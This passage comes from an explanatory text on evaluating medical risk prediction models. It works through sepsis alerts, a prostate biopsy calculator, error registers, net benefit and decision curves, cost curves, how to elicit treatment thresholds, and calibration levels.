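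| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model was no better than chance at the only time when a warning would have given clinicians new information. Clinicians' suspicion leaking into the model through their orders is probably not the whole explanation, because there is also less information about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than that of Epic's model.

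Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different method, addresses some of the earlier criticisms and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, which is a real improvement where the first version failed. False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

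The label is still a problem. The 2026 study used Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition, and identified suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so it could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The onset time under Sepsis-3 may also be too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition.

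### Missing data and small samples

Missing data can distort a model during training, when developers drop incomplete records or fill the gaps with guesses, and during use. The second version of Epic's model gives unreliable predictions in the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues followed Epic's advice and discarded those predictions. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases from the analysis, depending on the health system. These patients had become septic within the hour, before the model could produce a usable score, so the published accuracy doesn't apply to them. Readers of such a study need to know how many patients were excluded as well as the AUROC.

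A blank field can do more damage when the software accepts it. Suppose the 65-year-old man from the Radtke example should have an MRI score of 5, but the score is missing. If the software enters a zero, the formula adds nothing for the scan, as it would for a score of 1, and his risk appears as 0.10 instead of 0.71. Nothing on the screen reveals the error, and he may well go home with a cancer that the scan had shown.

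Small training samples make individual estimates unstable, as the ovarian cancer experiment by Barreñada and colleagues showed, and small test samples make it hard to tell how often a model misses people. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers commonly report performance as a single figure to two or three decimal places, even when the test sample is too small to support that precision. If a test sample includes 34 cancers, as the Salzburg study's did, and a model flags 31 of them, its measured sensitivity is 91%, but the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 97%. In the biopsy clinic, with its 200 cancers, that interval corresponds to missing between about 6 and 46 men.

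### The training loss

Training a model involves adjusting its parameters to minimise the training loss, a total penalty for errors, without fitting the quirks of the training data. Karaca argues that building a binary classifier, which sorts cases into two classes, therefore means minimising inductive risk.

A data set never determines a unique model, so developers have to make choices that the data leave open. One is the cost matrix, a table that gives a penalty for each kind of error and usually zero for a correct answer. The computer then finds the parameters with the lowest total penalty, so different penalties produce different models from the same data. Karaca thinks the penalties should reflect the users' "inductive risk profile", meaning how much risk of error they can tolerate. A bank that fears bad debts will penalize accepting an unreliable borrower more heavily than rejecting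 a reliable one. In cancer diagnosis, developers penalize a missed case more heavily than a false alarm.

Leaving out the cost matrix still implies a judgment that the two errors are equally bad, because they are penalized equally. In the biopsy clinic, a classifier that sent all 1,000 men home would be right about 800 of them. It would be more accurate than any classifier that found all 200 cancers but led to more than 200 unnecessary biopsies, though few patients or doctors would prefer sending everyone home.

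Karaca's argument is persuasive for classifiers that give only a verdict, like the bank's. It is weaker for models that estimate a probability, because their developers can train them without weighting the errors and let somebody else weigh the consequences later, much as Jeffrey wanted. Weighting the errors in training can even do harm. Suppose the developers of the biopsy model count each man with cancer nine times, because they think a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This multiplies the estimated odds of cancer by nine. A man whose true risk is 0.10 has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 1, so the software displays a risk of 0.50.

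A clinic that knew about the weighting could offer biopsies at a displayed risk of 50% and select the same men it would have selected at 10% without the weighting. A clinic that didn't know might choose a 10% threshold for the same reason as the developers. It would then offer biopsies to men whose true risk was as low as 1.2%, and the extra harm from this double precaution would fall on healthy men.

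Karaca also partly agrees with Jeffrey about testing. On this account, measuring how well a model fits the test data doesn't involve social values, but deciding whether the fit is good enough for a particular use does. Choosing the test data can also involve them, for example when developers make sure the data represent different groups fairly.

### The place of use

A model that works well where it was developed can be unreliable elsewhere because the patients, equipment or working habits differ. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the original Epic model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, arguably the hospitals that most needed a good warning system.

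Thresholds may not transfer either. The score at which Epic's second version detected 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more of its septic patients if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. A local test before launch will detect only differences that already exist. A model's performance can change later as the hospital's treatments, laboratory methods and patients change, so Cabitza and colleagues recommend continued monitoring once the model is in use.

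### Mistakes and value judgments

One could reasonably object that many of these errors are ordinary mistakes. Entering a zero for a missing scan is bad programming, and using antibiotic treatment as a predictor for early warning of sepsis is bad statistics. A competent team would correct both, whatever it thought about the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. The term "value judgment" isn't much use if it covers every error in a model.

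Karaca borrows a test from the philosopher Wendy Parker, by which a choice is "epistemically unforced" if the evidence gives no decisive reason to prefer one option to all the others. By this test the zero is a mistake, since nobody could defend it on any view of the harms. But the choice of spending as a label for need was unforced. Obermeyer and colleagues found that all their labels predicted the various outcomes reasonably well and that people could justify any of them, so the choice had to depend partly on what the programme was for.

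The antibiotics fall in between, because they are a poor predictor for warning doctors early but would be useful for counting sepsis cases after patients had gone home. Singh, though a critic, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Once a team has settled the purpose, some choices that looked open have a right answer.

The test has a limit, because an unforced choice need not express anyone's values. Developers may use spending data simply because insurers already collect them. Parker herself thinks a related argument about climate models exaggerates the influence of social values. By contrast, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that people who think values enter only through the data and the final decision overlook value-laden choices in the program's design. Johnson seems right that such choices exist,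 and the cost matrix is a clear example. But when developers choose something for convenience, it would be better to say that someone should have weighed the consequences than to claim that the developers secretly did.

The objection therefore succeeds for some of the errors, but they still involve inductive risk, because how hard a team should look for an ordinary mistake depends on the harm it could do. A biopsy calculator needs much more testing with blank fields than a program that recommends films. The distinction between mistakes and unforced choices matters more for deciding who should act. Developers can correct a mistake themselves, but they should show an unforced choice to the hospital and its patients before building it into the model.

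### An error register for the biopsy clinic

An error register lists the ways a model could go wrong, with a check for each. The one below gives one plausible error for each design choice in the biopsy model. A real register would have several rows for some choices and name the person responsible for each check.

| Choice | Possible error | Consequence | Likely to be noticed? | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
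| Question | The model predicts any cancer, including harmless tumours | Men have biopsies and treatment they did not need | Unlikely, because every tumour found looks like a success | Ask urologists and patients which findings would change treatment |
| Outcome label | Developers count men who never had a biopsy as free of cancer | Risks are too low and men with cancer go home | Very unlikely, because the test data contain the same error | Trace these men through a cancer registry |
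| Patients sampled | The data cover only men whom doctors had already selected using MRI | Risks are probably too high for unselected men, who have unnecessary biopsies | Fairly likely, once biopsies find fewer cancers than predicted | Compare the training patients with the clinic's own, and test each group separately |
| Predictors and timing | Radiologists revised some MRI scores after seeing the biopsy result | The model misses more cancers in use than in testing | Unlikely before launch | Retest with the original, dated reports |
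| Missing data | The software enters zero for a missing MRI score | Some men at high risk appear to be at low risk | Unlikely, because the displayed risk looks normal | Enter invented patients with blank fields |
| Sample size | The test data include too few cancers | The model may miss far more men than the headline figure suggests | Likely if the developers publish intervals | Count the cancers and calculate the interval for sensitivity |
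| Training loss | Developers give extra weight to cancers without telling the clinic | Many healthy men have biopsies | Likely within months | Ask for the weights, and compare the average predicted risk with the share of men who have cancer |
| Place of use | The clinic's radiologists give lower MRI scores than those in the training data | Risks are too low and cancers go undetected | Unlikely, because men sent home have no biopsy | Have outside radiologists score a sample of the clinic's scans |

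The clinic can first rank the rows by combining the consequence of each error with its likelihood, following the standard definition of risk used in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022). It should then give extra weight to errors that would stay hidden, such as those that send men home, because they harm patients for longer.

On this basis, the outcome label is probably the design choice where an error would do the most harm. Suppose the training records cover 1,000 men like those at the clinic, and 60 of the 200 with cancer never had a biopsy. The records then show only 140 cancers, so the model's average predicted risk will be about 14% when it should be 20%. Other records from the same source will also show a rate of about 14%, so testing the model on them will appear to confirm it. The underestimate will be worst for the kinds of men doctors seldom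 sent for biopsy, who are also the most likely to be sent home again.

It makes sense for the clinic to do the quick checks immediately, whatever their rank, and to start tracing men through a cancer registry at the same time. The tracing could take years, while entering a few invented patients with blank fields takes an afternoon and might uncover an error almost as dangerous. Until the results arrive, the clinic could use the model to suggest additional biopsies but not to cancel any that its doctors would otherwise offer.

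## Turning the costs of errors into a threshold and a test of usefulness

Most people would agree that a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy, but someone must judge how much worse before the biopsy clinic can set its decision threshold. The clinic can also use that judgment to check whether using the model would do more good than offering every man a biopsy, which a good AUROC doesn't establish.

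### From two harms to a threshold

Let p be a man's risk of cancer. Let B be the benefit of a biopsy to a man who has cancer, compared with going home undiagnosed, and let H be the harm of a biopsy to a man who doesn't have it, compared with going home. The expected gain from a biopsy is p × B − (1 − p) × H. This is positive when p / (1 − p) is greater than H / B, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

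The right-hand side is the decision threshold. A man whose risk is exactly at the threshold can expect to do equally well with or without a biopsy. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, H is 1 and B is 9, so the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. For the two men with a 15% risk who needed different advice, the threshold is 9% if a missed cancer is ten times as bad and 25% if it is three times as bad.

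Only the ratio of B to H matters, so nobody has to measure either in pounds or years of life. Similarly, according to *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves*, assigning a value to each of the four possible outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives) leads to the same decisions as using a single threshold.

B is the difference in harm between a missed cancer and a found one, since a found cancer still does harm, so "nine times as bad" is only shorthand. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give an example for ovarian tumours in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They estimate that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is found and treated, 5% of those who have unnecessary surgery and 0% of healthy women left alone. H is then 5 and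 B is 95 − 15 = 80, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents one in ten heart attacks and gives 1% of the people who take it an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking if the risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If it prevented one in five, the threshold would fall to 5%. A threshold can therefore go out of date when a treatment improves, even if nobody's values have changed.

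### Net benefit in the biopsy clinic

The threshold determines which men the model flags, but the clinic still needs to know whether it should use the model at all. It could offer a biopsy to everyone or to no one, and statisticians call these policies "treat all" and "treat none". Net benefit puts all three on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. The term t/(1 − t) equals H/B and converts unnecessary biopsies into an equivalent number of found cancers. At a threshold of 0.10, the harm of nine unnecessary biopsies equals the benefit of finding one cancer.

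Suppose the model flags 600 of the clinic's 1,000 men at this threshold, and 185 of them have cancer. The other 415 have an unnecessary biopsy. The model's net benefit is 0.185 − 0.415/9 = 0.139. Treating all finds all 200 cancers but leads to 800 unnecessary biopsies, so its net benefit is 0.200 − 0.800/9 = 0.111. Treating none always has a net benefit of zero.

A net benefit of 0.139 is equivalent to finding 139 cancers per 1,000 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Compared with biopsying everyone, the model spares 385 healthy men a biopsy but misses 15 cancers. Missing those 15 is weighted as heavily as 135 unnecessary biopsies, so the net gain is equivalent to 250 fewer unnecessary biopsies with no cancers missed.

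At a threshold of 0.20, a missed cancer counts as only four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The model now flags 400 men, of whom 160 have cancer, and its net benefit is 0.160 − 0.240/4 = 0.100. Treating all has a net benefit of zero, because one in five of these men has cancer and the four unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found cancel the benefit of finding it. The model's lead over the better of the two simple policies grows from 0.028 to 0.100.

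At the higher threshold, the clinic sends home another 200 men, whose predicted risks lie between 10% and 20%. Of these, 175 avoid an unnecessary biopsy and 25 have a cancer that the clinic misses, so seven unnecessary biopsies are avoided for each missed cancer. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy would accept that trade-off, but someone who thinks it is nine times as bad would not.

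| Policy | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit if a missed cancer is 9 times as bad | Net benefit if it is 4 times as bad | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all | 200 | 800 | 0.111 | 0 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Model, threshold 0.10 | 185 | 415 | 0.139 | 0.081 | 57% | 0.46 |
| Model, threshold 0.20 | 160 | 240 | 0.133 | 0.100 | 72% | 0.53 |
| Treat none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |

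The net benefits of 0.139 and 0.100 use different exchange rates, so the larger figure does not show that 0.10 is the better threshold. Within each net benefit column, the threshold that matches the weighting has the highest net benefit.

### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit at each threshold in a plausible range. Treating no one gives a flat line at zero. The line for treating everyone starts at the share of patients who have the condition and falls as the threshold rises, reaching zero when the threshold equals that share. A model is worth considering if its line is above both throughout the range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose.

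Many models fail the test of usefulness. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) discusses a comparison of two models for men with raised PSA, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUROC was somewhat miscalibrated, so the usual statistics did not show which model to use, if either. The decision curve showed that neither model did better than biopsying every man unless the risk threshold was above 30%, and few men would require a risk that high before agreeing to a biopsy.

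Clinicians who find the graph hard to read can make the same check with two familiar figures. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves that a model does better than treating none exactly when the positive predictive value is above the threshold, and better than treating all exactly when the rate of disease among unflagged patients is below it. In the clinic, at a threshold of 0.10, 31% of the flagged men have cancer and just under 4% of the unflagged men do, so the model does better than both alternatives.

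Researchers sometimes choose a threshold by finding where on the curve their model does best. Vickers and colleagues call this a fundamental misunderstanding, because the threshold has to come from the harms of each error, and the curve can only show how the model performs at that threshold. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a recent prostate study, compared a model with a fixed rule for deciding on biopsy in about 260 patients. At a threshold of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies without missing any more significant cancers than the rule did. At 30%, it avoided 65 but missed six more cancers. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% therefore spared about 15 men without significant cancer a biopsy, at the expense of six missed cancers. The higher threshold would suit only a man who thinks a missed cancer is less than about two and a half times as bad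 as an unnecessary biopsy. The study also reports that net benefit was highest at 25%, but this is not a reason to choose that threshold.

Net benefit leaves out the burden of running the model, which may matter here because the model needs an MRI scan. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients it would be worth putting through a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting one divided by that number from the model's net benefit. If the clinic would scan up to 50 men to find one cancer, it subtracts 0.02, and the model's net benefit falls from 0.139 to 0.119, which is still better than offering everyone a biopsy. If it would scan only 30, the net benefit falls to 0.106, and the clinic would do better to skip the scans and offer everyone a biopsy.

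### The 2025 guidance on performance measures

Net benefit is one of many performance measures. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 of them and sorted them into five domains in their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025).

| Domain | Question | Recommended | Advised against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do patients with the condition get higher predicted risks? | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve, partial AUROC |
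| Calibration | Do predicted risks match observed rates? | Calibration plot | None |
| Overall performance | How close are predicted risks to the actual outcomes? | Plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the condition | Discrimination slope, mean absolute prediction error |
| Classification | Are patients on the correct side of the threshold? | None | Accuracy, balanced accuracy, Youden index, diagnostic odds ratio, kappa, F1, Matthews correlation coefficient |
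| Clinical utility | Does the model lead to better decisions? | Net benefit with a decision curve, or expected cost with a cost curve | None |

A measure must be "proper", meaning that no model has a better expected score than one that gives the correct risks, and it must have a clear focus, meaning that it either describes statistical performance alone or properly accounts for the harms of each error. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and 14 meet one. F1, a popular score in machine learning, meets neither.

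Sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values are improper too, since anyone can raise sensitivity by flagging more people. Van Calster and colleagues accept them as descriptive measures if researchers report them in pairs. They object to the area under the precision-recall curve because it ignores true negatives, which here are the healthy men spared a biopsy.

Many researchers prefer that measure, or F1, when a disease is rare, arguing that the AUROC then looks too good. According to the guidance, this confuses how rare a disease is with how harmful each error is. That seems right, because rarity depends on the population while the harms depend on the decision, and missing a rare disease may do little harm or a lot. No AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, whether the disease is rare or common.

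Andrew Vickers, who helped to invent decision curves, co-wrote the guidance, so its support for them is no surprise. But readers can check mathematically whether a measure is proper.

### Weightings that nobody chose

Accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, weights both kinds of error equally, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. This is why sending everyone home has the highest accuracy in the clinic's table.

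F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of false negatives. It combines finding cancers and avoiding false alarms in one score, which implicitly sets how bad a missed cancer is relative to an unnecessary biopsy. The denominator equals the number of men flagged plus the number who have cancer. Flagging one more man with a risk of p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half of the current F1. The model's F1 at the 0.20 threshold is 0.53, so raising it further would mean no longer flagging men with risks below about 27%. That treats a missed cancer as 2.75 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With a better model whose F1 was 0.80, the cut-off would be 40% and a missed cancer would count as only 1.5 times as bad, even though improving the model does not make cancer less harmful.

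The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, has a similar fault. The threshold that maximizes it is the share of the clinic's patients who have the disease, so the implied harm of a missed cancer would change whenever that share changed.

These hidden weightings can make an improvement look like a failure. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, underestimated risk on average in the data on 894 women. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the risks, accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69% and F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76. The corrected model found about 13 more malignant tumours and wrongly flagged about 105 more women. At this threshold, one true positive is worth nine false positives, so the correction was very slightly beneficial, although net benefit stayed at 0.44.

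They also ran a simulation in which they knew every patient's true risk, again with a 10% threshold. The true risks had an accuracy of 41%. A distorted model, which pushed risks below 50% towards 0% and the rest towards 100%, had an accuracy of 74%. The distorted model's net benefit was 0.096, compared with 0.231 for the true risks and about 0.227 for treating everyone. A hospital that chose the more accurate model would therefore have done worse than one that treated everyone without using a model.

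Researchers apply the same weighting when they use the data to choose the threshold. Wynants and colleagues found that ADNEX made the fewest errors in their data at a threshold of 31%, far above the 6% that followed from their estimates of the harms. At 31%, the model detected 88% of cancers, compared with 98% at 6%. Another sample would also have produced a different "best" threshold, particularly if it was small.

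### Objections to net benefit

Net benefit is useful only if the threshold is well chosen, and the harms used to choose it can be hard to measure. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, which traces the formula to the philosopher Charles Peirce, objects that the profit from a true positive and the loss from a false positive are unknown in most applications. Hoessly also warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold has no connection to real harms.

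Vickers and colleagues answer that if nobody can say whether a risk of 40% is high or low, nobody can use the model to make a decision, so the question of its usefulness doesn't arise. This is a good reply to people who would rather not choose a threshold at all, but it doesn't justify a badly chosen one. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a study of a model for detecting MRSA (bacteria that resist common antibiotics), reports its main results at a "neutral" threshold of 50%. The paper states openly that this weights both errors equally. But "neutral" is a poor word for equal weighting, because it assumes that leaving a resistant infection untreated is no worse than giving somebody the wrong antibiotic, which is a substantial medical claim.

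Net benefit is a single number, so it can also hide large differences between models. Suppose another model finds 170 cancers at the 0.10 threshold, with 280 unnecessary biopsies. Its net benefit is 0.139, the same as the first model's, although it misses twice as many cancers. A clinic with a long queue might still prefer it because it leads to fewer unnecessary biopsies. Researchers should therefore publish the numbers of cancers found and unnecessary biopsies along with the net benefit.

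#### Sampling error

Researchers disagree about whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. Vickers and colleagues think that requiring a statistically significant improvement would do harm. They describe a hypothetical test of a biopsy model on 600 men, in which net benefit at a 10% threshold was 0.167 with the model and 0.157 with a biopsy for everyone. The difference is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men, but its 95% confidence interval just included zero. Showing a significant difference would take four or five times as many men at that threshold, about 12,000 at a threshold of 7.5%, and more than 250,000 at 5%. Meanwhile, a doctor has to advise the next patient, and the best advice is to choose the option with the higher expected benefit. They compare this to choosing between two buses, one that has got people to the station on time in 70% of cases and another that has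 done so in 67%. It makes sense to take the first, even if the difference is not statistically significant.

Kerr and colleagues, whose editorial Vickers and colleagues discuss, believe that policy makers need some measure of the uncertainty, especially where the current policy is to treat nobody. The two groups disagree less than it seems, since Vickers and colleagues also want to know how likely the model is to be the best option, and would use that probability to decide whether more research is worth the money.

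The bus comparison is persuasive for a doctor who already has the model on the screen. It is less persuasive for a hospital, because buying and installing software costs money and the hospital can keep its present policy while somebody collects more data. It seems best to publish the interval without making significance a condition of use. If the biopsy clinic's figures came from a test on 1,000 men, the model's advantage over treating all at the 0.10 threshold would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.019 to 0.036, equivalent to 17 to 33 fewer unnecessary biopsies per 100 men. A hospital could act on that result, but with only 100 men the interval would run from almost zero to about 0.055.

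#### Harms to different people

Net benefit adds up gains and losses across patients, so one man's infection counts against another man's early diagnosis. This is less troubling when all the men face both possibilities. None knows beforehand whether he has cancer, and each can ask whether he would accept the exchange rate for himself.

The argument is weaker when other people bear the harm. Wynants and colleagues point out that where waiting lists are long, a false positive also delays care for somebody who needs it. H should then include that delay, which raises the threshold. A man deciding only for himself has no reason to count the delay, so a clinic with a waiting list has to add it for the other patients.

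An average can also hide poor performance in one group. The model misses 15 cancers among the 400 men it does not flag. Suppose 12 of those cancers are among 80 unflagged men from one ethnic group. Their cancer rate would be 15%, above the threshold, so by Hoessly's test the men in that group would be better off if they all had a biopsy. The clinic's overall net benefit would still be 0.139. The remedy is to calculate net benefit separately for each group that is large enough.

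### Cost curves

Computer scientists have a rival method, the cost curve, which shows the expected cost of a model's errors. It weights false negatives and false positives by their respective costs and adds them, so lower is better. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compare decision curves with one type of cost curve, the Brier curve. It uses the same threshold formula as decision curves and makes the two costs add up to 2, so at threshold t a false negative costs 2(1 − t) and a false positive costs 2t.

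In the clinic, at a threshold of 0.10, a missed cancer costs 1.8 and an unnecessary biopsy 0.2. The expected cost per man is 0.11 with the model, 0.16 for treating all and 0.36 for treating none. The ranking is the same as before, and Millard and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree on which model is best at a single threshold.

Net benefit and Brier curves can disagree when somebody combines results from several thresholds. Younger men may reasonably have a lower threshold than older men, because they have more years to lose from a missed cancer and fewer complications from a biopsy. Net benefit gives a found cancer the value of 1 at every threshold, so adding the figures for men of 50 and men of 80 assumes that both gain equally from a diagnosis. A Brier curve lets that value fall as the threshold rises, which is more realistic here, but the rate at which it falls is fixed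 and has no basis in medicine. Millard and colleagues recommend working out the costs for the particular case, and there seems to be no good substitute.

The original type of cost curve uses whichever cut-off gives the lowest cost in the test data, even if the harms imply a different threshold. For ADNEX, with a missed cancer counted as nine times as harmful as a false positive, that cut-off was 6% instead of 10%, because the predicted risks were too low. This probably makes a model look better than it would be in practice, since a new hospital wouldn't know the best cut-off in advance. But it also shows how much a hospital could gain by correcting the predicted risks, and Millard and colleagues explain how to add the same information to a decision curve. For a clinic with one decision to make, a decision curve is simpler, mainly because doctors can picture a number of cancers found or biopsies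 avoided.

### Asking people about the two harms

Few people can say what B/H is when asked directly. Vickers and colleagues suggest starting from extremes. Nearly everyone would decline a biopsy at a risk of 1% and accept one at 99%, so the interviewer can move both figures towards the middle until the person is no longer sure. The interviewer can also ask a doctor how many biopsies they would do to find one significant cancer in patients like this one. An answer of ten means a threshold of 10%, because nine of the ten would be unnecessary.

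A doctor's threshold for treatment can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014) interviewed 242 mostly young doctors in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about treating suspected tuberculosis when the laboratory test is negative. They calculated the doctors' threshold in four ways.

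| Source of the weights | Missed case compared with needless treatment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' ratings of each error on a 10-point scale | 3 times as bad | 25% |
| Published rates of death and illness | 16 times | 5.9% |
| Doctors' own estimates of those rates | 33 times | 2.9% |
| The same estimates, adjusted for regret | 48 times | 2% |

So the same doctors might treat a patient at a risk of 2% or wait until it reaches 25%. The rating scale may partly explain this, because a doctor who rates needless treatment at even one point out of ten can't rate a missed case as more than ten times as bad. Questions about trade-offs, such as how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one cancer, have no such limit.

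In the interviews, the doctors also overestimated the chance of dying from the treatment, putting it at 0.7%, about eight times the published rate of 0.09%. It therefore makes sense to give people the best available figures before asking about their values. For a biopsy, these would include the rates of infection and pain for the method the clinic uses, and the chance that finding the cancer now will prevent a death.

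Interviewers should then convert the answer into other terms and read it back. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* gives the example of a hypothetical guideline group that recommends more aggressive treatment after a heart attack if the risk of death within 30 days is above 2%. This threshold implies that the benefit of treating a patient who needs it is 49 times the harm of treating one who doesn't. If that ratio surprises members of the group, they may want to reconsider the threshold.

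### When people disagree

Even experts with the same evidence disagree about where to set the threshold. Wynants and colleagues note that American cardiologists lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment in 2013, and that a national task force on preventive care later set a higher one.

Some of these differences are about facts, as with the deaths from tuberculosis treatment, and better evidence may settle them. Averaging doesn't work well for differences in values, because the result depends on which quantity is averaged and may match nobody's view. Suppose half of a patient group would have a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer and the other half at 20%. The average threshold is 12.5%, which implies that a missed cancer is seven times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. But the two halves think a missed cancer is 19 times and 4 times as bad, and the average of those is 11.5, which gives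 a threshold of 8%.

A range of thresholds is more useful than a single one. Wynants and colleagues recommend asking for the smallest and largest number of false positives that are tolerable for each true positive. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range from 5% (19 false positives per true positive) to 40% (three false positives for every two true positives). *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose the range with clinical experts and patient focus groups before analysing the data. Otherwise they could pick the thresholds that make their model look good.

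If the model has the highest net benefit across the whole range of thresholds, the clinic can adopt it without agreeing on a single threshold, because everyone would be better off with it. If it does best in only part of the range, the clinic can restrict it to patients whose preferences fall in that part or wait for a better model. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a prostate cancer model was better than biopsying everyone, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%.

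The biopsy clinic has tested the model only at thresholds of 10% and 20%, so it should also test it at 5% before offering it to men who are especially afraid of cancer. At 5%, biopsying every man has a net benefit of 0.158, and the model will do better only if fewer than one in 20 of the men it places below the threshold have cancer. The clinic still needs a default threshold, such as 10%, but a man who would accept 20 biopsies to find one cancer can use 5% for his own decision.

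## Checking what a stated probability is worth

The biopsy clinic's 10% threshold works as intended only if about 10% of the men with a displayed risk of 10% have cancer. If the software overestimates risk, the clinic is in effect using a lower threshold than it chose, even if the model ranks the men well.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, in British general practice. In a test on 2 million patients, their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham 206. Framingham would therefore have led to a lot of overtreatment, despite its slightly higher AUROC.

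*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, reports that calibration is the measure most often missing from studies of machine learning models in medicine, even studies that claim to have validated a model externally.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must agree | How to check it |
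|---|---|---|
| Mean (calibration in the large) | The average predicted risk and the overall rate of the outcome | Compare the two figures, or see whether the calibration intercept is near 0 |
| Weak | The average, and also the spread of the predicted risks | See whether the calibration slope is near 1 as well |
| Moderate | The predicted risk and the observed rate, at every level of risk | Draw a calibration plot |
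| Strong | The predicted risk and the actual rate, for every combination of predictor values | Not possible in practice |

Checking calibration in the large requires only two averages, the mean predicted risk and the observed rate of the outcome. Both calculators in the Salzburg study failed this check, because the Radtke calculator overestimated risk and the Alberts calculator underestimated it.

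The intercept and slope come from fitting a simple equation to the test data:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

To measure calibration in the large, statisticians hold b at 1 and estimate a, the calibration intercept. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk on average, and a positive one means that it underestimates risk. They then let b vary to estimate the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 90% actually have a 75% risk, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a 25% risk. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the average.

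Slopes below 1 are common in new patients because models partly fit the quirks of their training data. *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023) describes a model whose slope was 1.01 in the development data, even after a correction for this problem, and 0.78 in outside patients. Differences between the two groups of patients may explain the fall, but it shows that a good slope in development data does not guarantee a good slope elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues found a slope of 0.93 for ADNEX (95% interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predicted risks was about right. Those risks were still too low on average, so readers need a measure of average error as well as the slope.

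A model for blocked coronary arteries had both faults. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, where 44% of 4,888 patients had it, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63. This intercept means that the odds of disease were about a third of what the model predicted, so the model overestimated risk in Innsbruck. The disease rates alone would have suggested that it would underestimate risk there.

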